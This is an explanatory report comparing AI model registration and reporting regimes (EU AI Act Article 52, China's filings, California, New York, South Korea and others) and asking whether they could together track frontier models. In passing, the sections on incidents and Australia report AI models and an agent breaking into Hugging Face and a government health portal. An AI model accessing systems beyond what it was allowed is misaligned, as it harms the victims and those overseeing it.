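# Can many small national AI model registries add up to global visibility of frontier capabilities?

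## What a model registry records and what global visibility would mean

A model registry is a government record of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, based on information that developers must register, notify or report by law. Governments have long kept such records for companies, medical devices, pesticides, cars and nuclear material. AI registries are of interest mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies build these models, and officials know little about them beyond what the companies publish or must disclose by law. Several governments now impose such duties, each with its own form, threshold and secrecy rules, but models and their effects cross borders freely, so no national registry will have complete information. Whether many registries together could provide it depends first on what information global visibility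 requires.

### Frontier models and training compute

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing views of the term: that it refers to capability relative to other models, to capability combined with severe danger, or to the amount of computing used in training, or that it is mere hype. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A definition like this depends on what other models can do, so a model can qualify in January and not in December without having changed, and a developer cannot always tell in advance whether its next model will qualify.

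Legislators usually prefer something a company can count, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The total does not depend on how fast the hardware runs, though *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly spells out FLOPs as operations "per second". *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from the office of US Representative Trahan, would class a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to carry out that many, while a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days.

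### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of a registry for such models goes back to July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that only the companies knew what they were building and which safety tests they ran, and that "even they can only guess about what their peers have". The three proposed that governments set up national registries for models at or slightly above GPT-4's level and require developers to disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the models themselves, but it would be unlawful for anyone, including customers, to use an unregistered one. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that the threshold marked the limit of the state's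 knowledge and was never an estimate of where danger begins.

A year later McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), with Hadfield again among them, developed the sketch into a full design in *AI Model Registries*. The registry would help officials follow the technology and its risks, help regulators identify the models that a given rule covers, give legislators evidence for new rules, and build expertise in the civil service. Before releasing a model publicly, developers would file a short list of facts about it, ranging from training compute to security practices, and they would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to select models by tested capability, but they judged the tests of 2024 too weak and used compute, data and model size as proxies. They conceded that better algorithms would let later models do more with the same compute, so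 the thresholds would need continual adjustment.

The proposal called for national registries because fines and bans on unregistered models need a state with courts to enforce them. It also called for the registries to be interoperable, so that registering in several countries would be little more burdensome for a developer than registering in one. The aim at the time was to spare companies paperwork. The proposal included less detail on how one government would gain access to another's entries, though it did anticipate rapid sharing across borders after an extreme event, modeled on disease surveillance and nuclear material registries.

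What counts as one model is not obvious. GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family by its most capable members, with a complete new filing only when a version exceeds the previous best by a set margin, for instance 20 percent in size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers alter their models' weights almost weekly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models. That may well be the right way to write safety duties, but it is not enough for visibility, because officials with only a list of companies would know whom to contact but not which models each company has.

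### Registration and licensing

Registration requires a developer to tell the government what models it has, while licensing requires it to get permission first. A licensing authority needs criteria for refusing permission. McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their registry design because AI safety tests and standards were still immature, and officials would have been enforcing rules whose effects were poorly understood. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published in the same month as the first registry proposal, did include licences among its options, for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them.

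In practice, the line between registration and licensing is not sharp. If customers may use only registered models, a government can end a model's lawful use by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Developers can still register without an examination, but officials gain one of the main powers of a licensing authority.

Events in the United States in 2026 show how quickly a voluntary disclosure scheme can move towards government control. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary programme for frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created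 a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and "licensing" is its own label for a series of separate acts. Still, the timing alone would make a developer cautious, because a company that expects a filing to lead to a stop order has a reason to file late and disclose little.

### The questions an official should be able to answer

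"Global visibility" means little until it becomes a set of questions that an official could answer on a given day:

- Which frontier models exist, released or not?
- Who controls them, and where?
- What can they do?
- How fast is that changing?
- What has gone wrong?

The words "released or not" matter a lot because McKernon and colleagues tied registration to public release. They reasoned that earlier filings would be less reliable and would burden laboratories with paperwork for experiments that never reach the public. They accepted that a model can do harm before release and left the matter to later policy. This trigger now looks like the weakest part of the design. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and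 that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In August, Anthropic described one such model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation and has no plans to release it. A registry that waits for public release would not include Model 2 or its successors.

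Release can also be partial. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a little over 40 organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If a registry entry allowed only "released" or "unreleased", either choice would misdescribe the model.

Control means the practical ability to run a model, change it or shut it off. The company that trained the model usually has that ability, but a cloud provider or a licensed customer may have part of it, and the developer's legal seat, the data centre and the users can be in three different countries. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so after its release officials can record who published it and when, but not everyone who controls it.

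A registry can record only what somebody has measured about a model's capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. So an honest, punctual and complete filing may still leave an official unsure what the model can do, and in that case the entry should record the uncertainty.

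Officials need dated entries, both old and new, to see the pace of change, and a registry that overwrites its records destroys that evidence. Anthropic noted that the step to Model 2 was smaller than the step from its Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. This comparison is useful, but Anthropic made it about its own models, and no outsider can yet make the same comparison across several developers' unreleased models.

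The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026 of what has gone wrong. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this partly to uncertainty about how far the EU's reporting duty extends. The Australian case shows why the question is global, since it involves an American developer, an Australian victim and a regulator in Brussels.

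### Five measures of an answer

Registries can answer any of these questions well or badly, and in different ways at once. Five measures separate the ways.

| Measure | What it asks | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of existing frontier models appears in at least one registry? | A company uses its strongest model only in-house, and no registry lists it. |
| Timeliness | How soon after a change does the entry change? | Officials learn of a new hacking ability at the half-yearly update, five months after the developer found it. |
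| Comparability | Does the same field mean the same thing in two registries? | One developer's compute figure includes later fine-tuning and another's leaves it out. |
| Accuracy | Does the entry match the facts? | A developer files a tenth of the true compute, and nobody checks. |
| Access | Can the officials who need the entry read it? | One government holds a warning that secrecy law forbids it to show an ally. |

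Coverage, the share of existing models that the registries record, is harder to measure. Officials can easily count the models in the registries, but they do not know how many exist, so they can only estimate the share using evidence from outside the registries.

Some evidence of how separately designed registers behave comes from a neighbouring field. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) gathered 8,368 records of AI that governments themselves use, from 17 sources covering 72 countries. Where a national register and a transnational one covered the same country, the paper looked for systems present in both. It confirmed 9 matches between the 1,507 records in the Dutch register and the 168 records for the Netherlands in the European repository Public Sector Tech Watch. Norway had the most matches, with 48. The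 comparison surely missed some true matches, since names and descriptions differ between sources, but the gap is so wide that missed matches probably do not explain all of it.

The forms also differed. Every register gave a system's name and the responsible organisation, but only the Dutch and American ones asked about risks. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields that Das and Guha compared, but agencies filled them in for only 55 percent of records on average, while Argentina's register had five fields and all were filled in. Registers set up within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than those set up further apart.

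Frontier registries have advantages over these because they cover a few dozen companies rather than thousands of public bodies, and they are backed by penalties. Matching entries should be much easier. The lack of drift towards a common format carries over, however, which suggests that governments wanting comparable registries will have to agree on the fields deliberately.

### Visible to whom

A registry can make an entry visible to one government, to all the governments in an arrangement, or to the public, and it may succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Hadfield says the registry she proposed serves "legibility to the state", meaning that officials know what exists and who answers for it. She treats public transparency as a separate goal for separate laws. The 2024 design would likewise let approved officials read the entries, while the public could look up only whether a given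 developer had registered a given model. McKernon and colleagues feared that publishing test results would help people misuse the models and that publishing compute figures would feed a race between companies.

Those are decent reasons for keeping entries from the public. They are much weaker reasons for keeping them from other governments, which need access for global visibility. A country could build a registry exactly as the 2024 plan describes and see its own developers' models clearly, while other governments got only a search box. It would also learn little about foreign models that nobody offers on its market, because foreign developers register to avoid losing access to that market.

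### Three ways of joining registries

With a central database, developers or national authorities would submit their entries to a single international store, using one form, and all the entries could be searched together. McKernon and colleagues imagined that countries might eventually adopt a shared registry like this. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a related proposal for an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise and monitor national regimes without replacing them. A central database would require political agreement on the form and the host, and holding every developer's secrets in one place would make it an exceptionally attractive target for thieves.

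A federation leaves each registry where it is and uses shared rules to make them searchable or combinable, so it can only provide information that at least one member has collected. Das and Guha recommend a version of this for public-sector registers, in which every register defines a small core the same way and can add optional modules. Governments can join one at a time and keep their most sensitive fields in their own registries. But they must match records across registries so that a model its developer has filed in three countries appears as one model.

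Under mutual recognition, a developer registers in one country and other governments accept that as compliance with their own rules. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, count it as a form of cooperation between institutions that can supplement aligned rules. They also urge governments to agree early on which models the rules should cover, because mutual recognition can leave gaps when coverage differs. Suppose one country registers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and another only those above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the first country's rule but not the second's. If the first country accepts the second's registrations as sufficient, it must either exclude such models from the agreement or go without records of them. Governments may be tempted to resolve such differences by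 settling on the lowest common denominator, which Howell and Ifayemi warn against.

Mutual recognition alone gives a government no new information, because the government accepts a filing made elsewhere and may never read it. Governments could combine mutual recognition with a federation. They would accept a single filing and require the authority that receives it to share an agreed set of core fields with the others, provided that authority's law lets it disclose confidential information.

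## Registration and reporting duties now in force

Among the governments with the most leverage over frontier developers, only the European Union and China require records that name individual general-purpose models. New York is opening a register of the companies that build them, while California relies on documents that developers publish and reports they send in confidence. The US federal government tests models by agreement with their makers. All of these schemes pass for registration or transparency laws, but officials get very different information from the developers who comply.

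### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations have basic duties on documentation and copyright. From 10²⁵ operations, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. The Act calls the upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers have to notify the European Commission only about models in this tier.

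*Article 52*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the procedure, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The second condition makes notification due much earlier, because training on this scale takes planning and companies reserve the computing power beforehand, so a developer can usually tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces beside the article, gives this as a reason for early notification. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts. In principle, the Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone outside the company can use it. The 2024 registry design would not have allowed this, because release triggered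 its registration duty.

A developer's notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in most cases means a compute figure and the method used to calculate it. Article 52 does not require the developer to describe what the model can do. The developer may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject them.

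The Commission can also put models on record itself, by designating one that a developer failed to report or one that falls below the threshold. For a model below the threshold, it weighs criteria such as size, test results and number of users. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. These powers make the EU regime less dependent on a single numerical threshold than the American state laws, none of which lets an official add a small but dangerous model by decision. California's legislators considered a similar power for SB 53 but dropped it, and even that version would have required the attorney general to get the legislature's permission.

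The number of notifications a developer must file depends on what counts as one model. In early guidance, the European Commission treated the different stages of a model's development as one model. Developers therefore do not have to file for every update, but one notification can cover a series of releases whose capabilities differ considerably, so officials need other sources to track the changes.

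The Act's coverage is less clear for models that never leave the company. It applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its commercial products could argue for or against the exemption. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the early trigger in Article 52 is less useful, because the developer may conclude that the duty does not apply.

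### Whether the EU has published its list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list would be the closest thing in the world to an official public register of frontier models. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU. That question is narrower than whether the list exists, but the Commission could have answered much of it by pointing to a current public list if it had one.

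Timing may be part of the explanation. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, under the Act as adopted. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

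The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. These are strong tools for questioning a known developer about a known model, but they help less when nobody has told the office that there is something to ask about. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post, as quoted by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

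### Model Reports and technical documentation

Most of the substance that an official would want comes instead through the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code sets out how developers can meet the Act's broadly worded duties. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its behaviour, and explains how the developer assessed and reduced the risks and why it judges them acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can accept a delay of up to fifteen working days if the developer sends an interim version. Signatories must update a report when the risks change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

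Model Reports would give far better information about what a model can do than notifications would. But the office receives them only from companies that signed the Code, and they arrive around release, long after the Article 52 notification is due. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company outside the Code must still comply with the Act, but it may show compliance in its own way, so its documents need not follow the same structure as those of other companies.

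The Code's transparency chapter supplies a standard form for technical documentation, with fields for training compute, energy use, data sources and model size. The form resembles a registry entry, but developers keep the completed copy themselves and give it to the AI Office only on request. The office therefore doesn't automatically receive the most detailed and comparable records in the EU regime.

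### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets up a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, which writers on the subject sometimes mistake for a model registry. A system is a product with a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people who want a loan, and it may or may not contain a general-purpose model. Hundreds of registered systems could run on one frontier model, and another frontier model that is popular for chat and coding might not be behind any entry. The database covers uses that legislators considered dangerous to people's rights or safety, and the registration form has no field for training compute.

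It will also stay largely empty for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, as Gao reports. In April, before the Omnibus was adopted, the European Commission listed among its other aims a lighter registration burden for systems that work in a high-risk area but perform a task that is not itself high-risk. It also aimed to centralise in the AI Office the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models, which would give the office some view of where the models end up. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 52, so the notification duty for frontier models is the same as in 2024.

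Member states otherwise supervise these systems, and by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The duties on models have an advantage here because a single office in Brussels administers them.

### China's two filings

China has run a register of algorithms since March 2022, well before anyone proposed one for frontier models. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation require a company to file within ten working days of launching an online service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most popular apps. The company gives its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a security self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes part of the filing under a number. In 2023, rules on "deep synthesis",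 the generation of text, images and sound, extended the same duty to generative tools.

The second filing is closer to a model registry. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment from companies whose public generative AI services have the same power to influence opinion. The regulator has turned this requirement into an approval procedure. Before launch, a company submits its assessment, data labelling rules and lists of blocked keywords to the provincial office, and the file then goes to the national regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the testing requirements, which include a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers from the model to at least 90 percent of a sample.

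China's regulator publishes the name of each approved model or service, the company behind it and the date. It counted 302 at the end of 2024, 238 of which had been added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that only call a model already on the national list go through a lighter registration with provincial offices, which 105 apps had completed by the end of 2024. These counts are far higher than any plausible number of Chinese frontier models. Because there is no compute threshold, the list can include both a small customer-service model and a leading laboratory's best system, and the public entries give no information that would distinguish them.

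The Chinese filing is therefore a condition of lawful launch, unlike the EU notification. This gives companies a much stronger reason to file than the fines, which are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules. However, the register is limited as a source on frontier capabilities because the tests concentrate on forbidden and harmful content and cover skills such as hacking far less. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it in-house, or sell it only abroad, without filing it.

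### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act does not set up a register.

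These companies must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. New York later copied both requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and reports as identical, so the New York text shows what a report contains. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

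The report does not have to state training compute, so a reader can infer from its existence only that the developer believes the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer may also include the report in the system card, the technical document that laboratories usually publish with a model. This keeps the burden low, but anyone comparing models has to work from web pages in different formats.

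SB 53's most promising provision for visibility, which receives little attention, requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Unlike the transparency reports and China's filings, they cover models that have not been released to customers. Developers must also report incidents to the same office within 15 days, JD Supra notes. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records law.

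Still, a summary of a risk assessment is a poor substitute for a registry entry on each model, because the law does not require the developer to name each model, give its training compute or report when internal use began. A company that uses three unreleased models could cover them all in one assessment and comply with a few paragraphs on its "internal frontier models", leaving the state unable to count them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

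Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with similar requirements and a large addition, independent audits of safety compliance. California legislators added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. An auditor inside a company could check whether its list of models is complete, but Illinois will not have such a list unless the audit reports include one.

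### New York's register of developers

New York is the only American state that has set up what is legally a register. The governor signed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, to register.

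*S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's amending bill, uses California's thresholds. Its definition of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. This matters when developers report the same figure to two registries, because they now use a great deal of compute in those later stages. The law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

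The registration duty itself is strict. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the oversight costs. The prohibition covers internal use, since operating a model does not require customers. But the contents of the statement are all about the company. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section in its final form, lists them:

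- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and its offices in New York
- its larger owners, from 5 percent for a private company and 50 percent for a listed one
- three contact persons who must answer the state's inquiries

No item listed for the statement identifies a developer's frontier models, so a developer with one model would file the same form as a developer with twelve. The drafters evidently had particular models in mind, because the section requires a new statement whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Otherwise, a developer renews the statement every two years or when the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

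This could change without new legislation. The developer must file the statement in the form that the oversight office prescribes, with "all the information required by the office". Officials could plausibly read those words as permission to ask for a list of frontier models with dates and compute figures. A developer might object that the legislature meant to require only the four kinds of information it named, and a court would have to decide. Still, anyone who wants an American state to keep a true model registry would find it much easier to get a page added to an existing form than to get a new statute passed.

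The Act also requires large developers to send the office the same kind of internal-use summaries as in California, but it gives the state more control over timing. A company that wants a schedule other than three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the authorities. Officials must restrict the summaries to authorised staff, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in most cases. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised figures on incidents. The law also lets the office share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, which will matter for any federation.

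The penalties for staying off the register are small. The office can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million qualifying threshold. The attorney general can also seek penalties for failing to transmit a required document, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and that wording may well cover the disclosure statement. Some older summaries, including the one on JD Supra, give the $10 million and $30 million figures that the March amendment replaced. By comparison, the EU's ceiling for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

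The institutions are very new. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still recruiting for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A research centre at Binghamton, backed by $55 million, will help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks. An office of this size should be able to register a few companies without strain, but it will be harder to read their quarterly summaries closely enough to notice an omission.

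### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

The United States once had a federal reporting duty that came close to a registry of models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training or planning to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to describe their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters, which would have given officials a second way to find unreported training runs. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

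State laws still use its threshold, but no new federal duty has replaced the old one. The voluntary programme of June 2026 lets participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The White House had earlier considered a stronger measure. In the spring, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which models with security implications would be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe".

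Most of the practical work happens under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. According to CSIS, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Because CAISI officials run the tests themselves, they probably know more about what these companies' models can do than they could learn from any register now in force. But each company decides which models to submit and when, and Meta was not among the five, so a model's absence from CAISI's files is not evidence that the model does not exist.

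The state duties may not last. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. If Congress replaced New York's and California's laws with a publication duty alone, the United States would lose its only compulsory reports on internal use. A federal law could instead improve visibility by collecting one set of model entries for the whole country. The New York Act already lets DIGIT accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, provided it receives copies.

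### South Korea and smaller countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers of AI systems that meet a compute threshold. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds criteria on how advanced and how risky a system is. Developers of systems that qualify must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Because developers report on individual systems, the ministry's files could become a small registry, though the Act does not set one up. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to make the submission.

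Korea's sanctions are weak. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (around $20,000), and the ministry announced at the outset that it would hold off on fines for at least a year. Compliance therefore depends largely on whether a few large companies value the Korean market enough to cooperate with the government.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in effect since March 2026, has a broader but less detailed notification duty. Providers classify their own systems as low, medium or high risk and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of medium- and high-risk systems through an online portal before anyone uses them. The law also provides for a national database of AI systems. As in the EU database, each entry describes a system and its use. Many of these systems may be built on a frontier model, but officials could trace it only if providers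 name it.

Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025 that likewise classifies systems by risk. The law has no compute threshold, so it does not single out frontier models. Australia has no registration duty in force. Chip Dispatch reports that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier laboratories after an OpenAI agent breached a government system.

Small countries rarely host frontier developers, so their main influence over those developers comes from controlling access to their markets. A duty to notify the government of AI uses gives these countries a valuable record of where AI operates in their own hospitals, banks and ministries, but it adds little to a count of the world's frontier models. To track those models, a country such as Vietnam would gain more from reading the EU's entries than from designing a longer form of its own.

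### Which regimes are registries of models

Article 52 of the EU AI Act in effect creates a registry of frontier models, though the Act never uses the word and the public list remains in doubt. China's generative AI filing registers models and services offered to the public, whatever their capability. New York will have a registry of developers. South Korea collects safety reports that could serve as a registry of the few systems above its threshold. California's law looks like a registry but isn't one. Illinois has a similar law, so it has no separate row in the table below. The EU high-risk database and Vietnam's portal are registries, but of something other than frontier models.

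| Regime | What goes on record | Threshold | Trigger and deadline | Who can read it | Main penalty | Registry of models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52 | Each model, with evidence that it meets the threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will | Commission; the law also requires a public list | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
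| EU Code of Practice | Model Report on abilities, risks and safeguards | Same models, signatories only | By market release; updates on material change | AI Office | None of its own | No, but it adds detail on notified models |
| EU high-risk database | AI systems and their purposes | High-risk uses | Before market release; main rules from December 2027 | Mostly public | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, systems |
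| China, generative AI filing | Model or service, with a security assessment | Public services able to influence opinion | Before launch | Regulator; names are public | Loss of permission to operate | Yes, for public services |
| California, SB 53 | Internal-use summaries and incidents; developers publish the rest | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Summaries every three months by default; reports at release | Emergency Services; published reports are open | $1 million per violation | No |
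| New York, RAISE Act | Company, offices, owners and contacts; separate internal-use summaries | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Registration by January 1, 2027; renewal every two years | DIGIT; company names are public | $1,000 a day; up to $3 million in court | No, developers |
| US federal agreements | Models that companies submit for testing | Set by agreement | Before release | Federal testers | None | No |
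| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of safety measures for each system | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria | After the developer carries out the measures | Ministry | 30 million won | Partly |
| Vietnam, AI law | System and its risk class | Medium or high risk | Before use | Ministry | Administrative fines | No, systems |

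## Working out which models the registries would catch

Several regimes in the table set the same threshold and apply to the same few companies. A new registry raises coverage only if it records a model that no other registry has, which will rarely happen if it copies another registry's rules. If California, New York, Illinois and South Korea each kept a complete list of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and every developer sold its models everywhere, the four lists would be identical. They would also add nothing to the EU's list, which would contain the same models and more because its threshold is ten times lower.

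### How many models exceed each threshold

Most public counts rely on Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates how much compute developers use. Using Epoch's data, CSIS reported that three models were above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By this count, the EU threshold of 10²⁵ catches about eighteen models, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ catches three.

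The true numbers are almost certainly higher. All three models in the top group date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 already had 33 models at or above 10²⁵, plus 22 that were probably smaller but could not be ruled out. The number of models ever released cannot fall, so the two counts must follow different rules. CSIS refers to models "currently on the market", which may leave out retired ones such as the original GPT-4. It may also have counted only models with a numerical estimate. Epoch's list gives no figure for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes them because their performance and their developers' resources suggest training on that scale.

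Missing disclosures make both counts less reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models, which outsiders would use to calculate compute. Epoch AI then has to estimate compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, fits a curve, and reads off the compute that would explain another model's scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴ is below it.

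Errors of this size matter most when few models are near the threshold. The 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold, while CSIS counts it above. The same list puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure it labels speculative, and CSIS does not include the model in its top group. Only nine of the 33 entries have high-precision estimates. A registry would replace these estimates with developers' own figures, which would be useful even if it listed no models unknown to outsiders.

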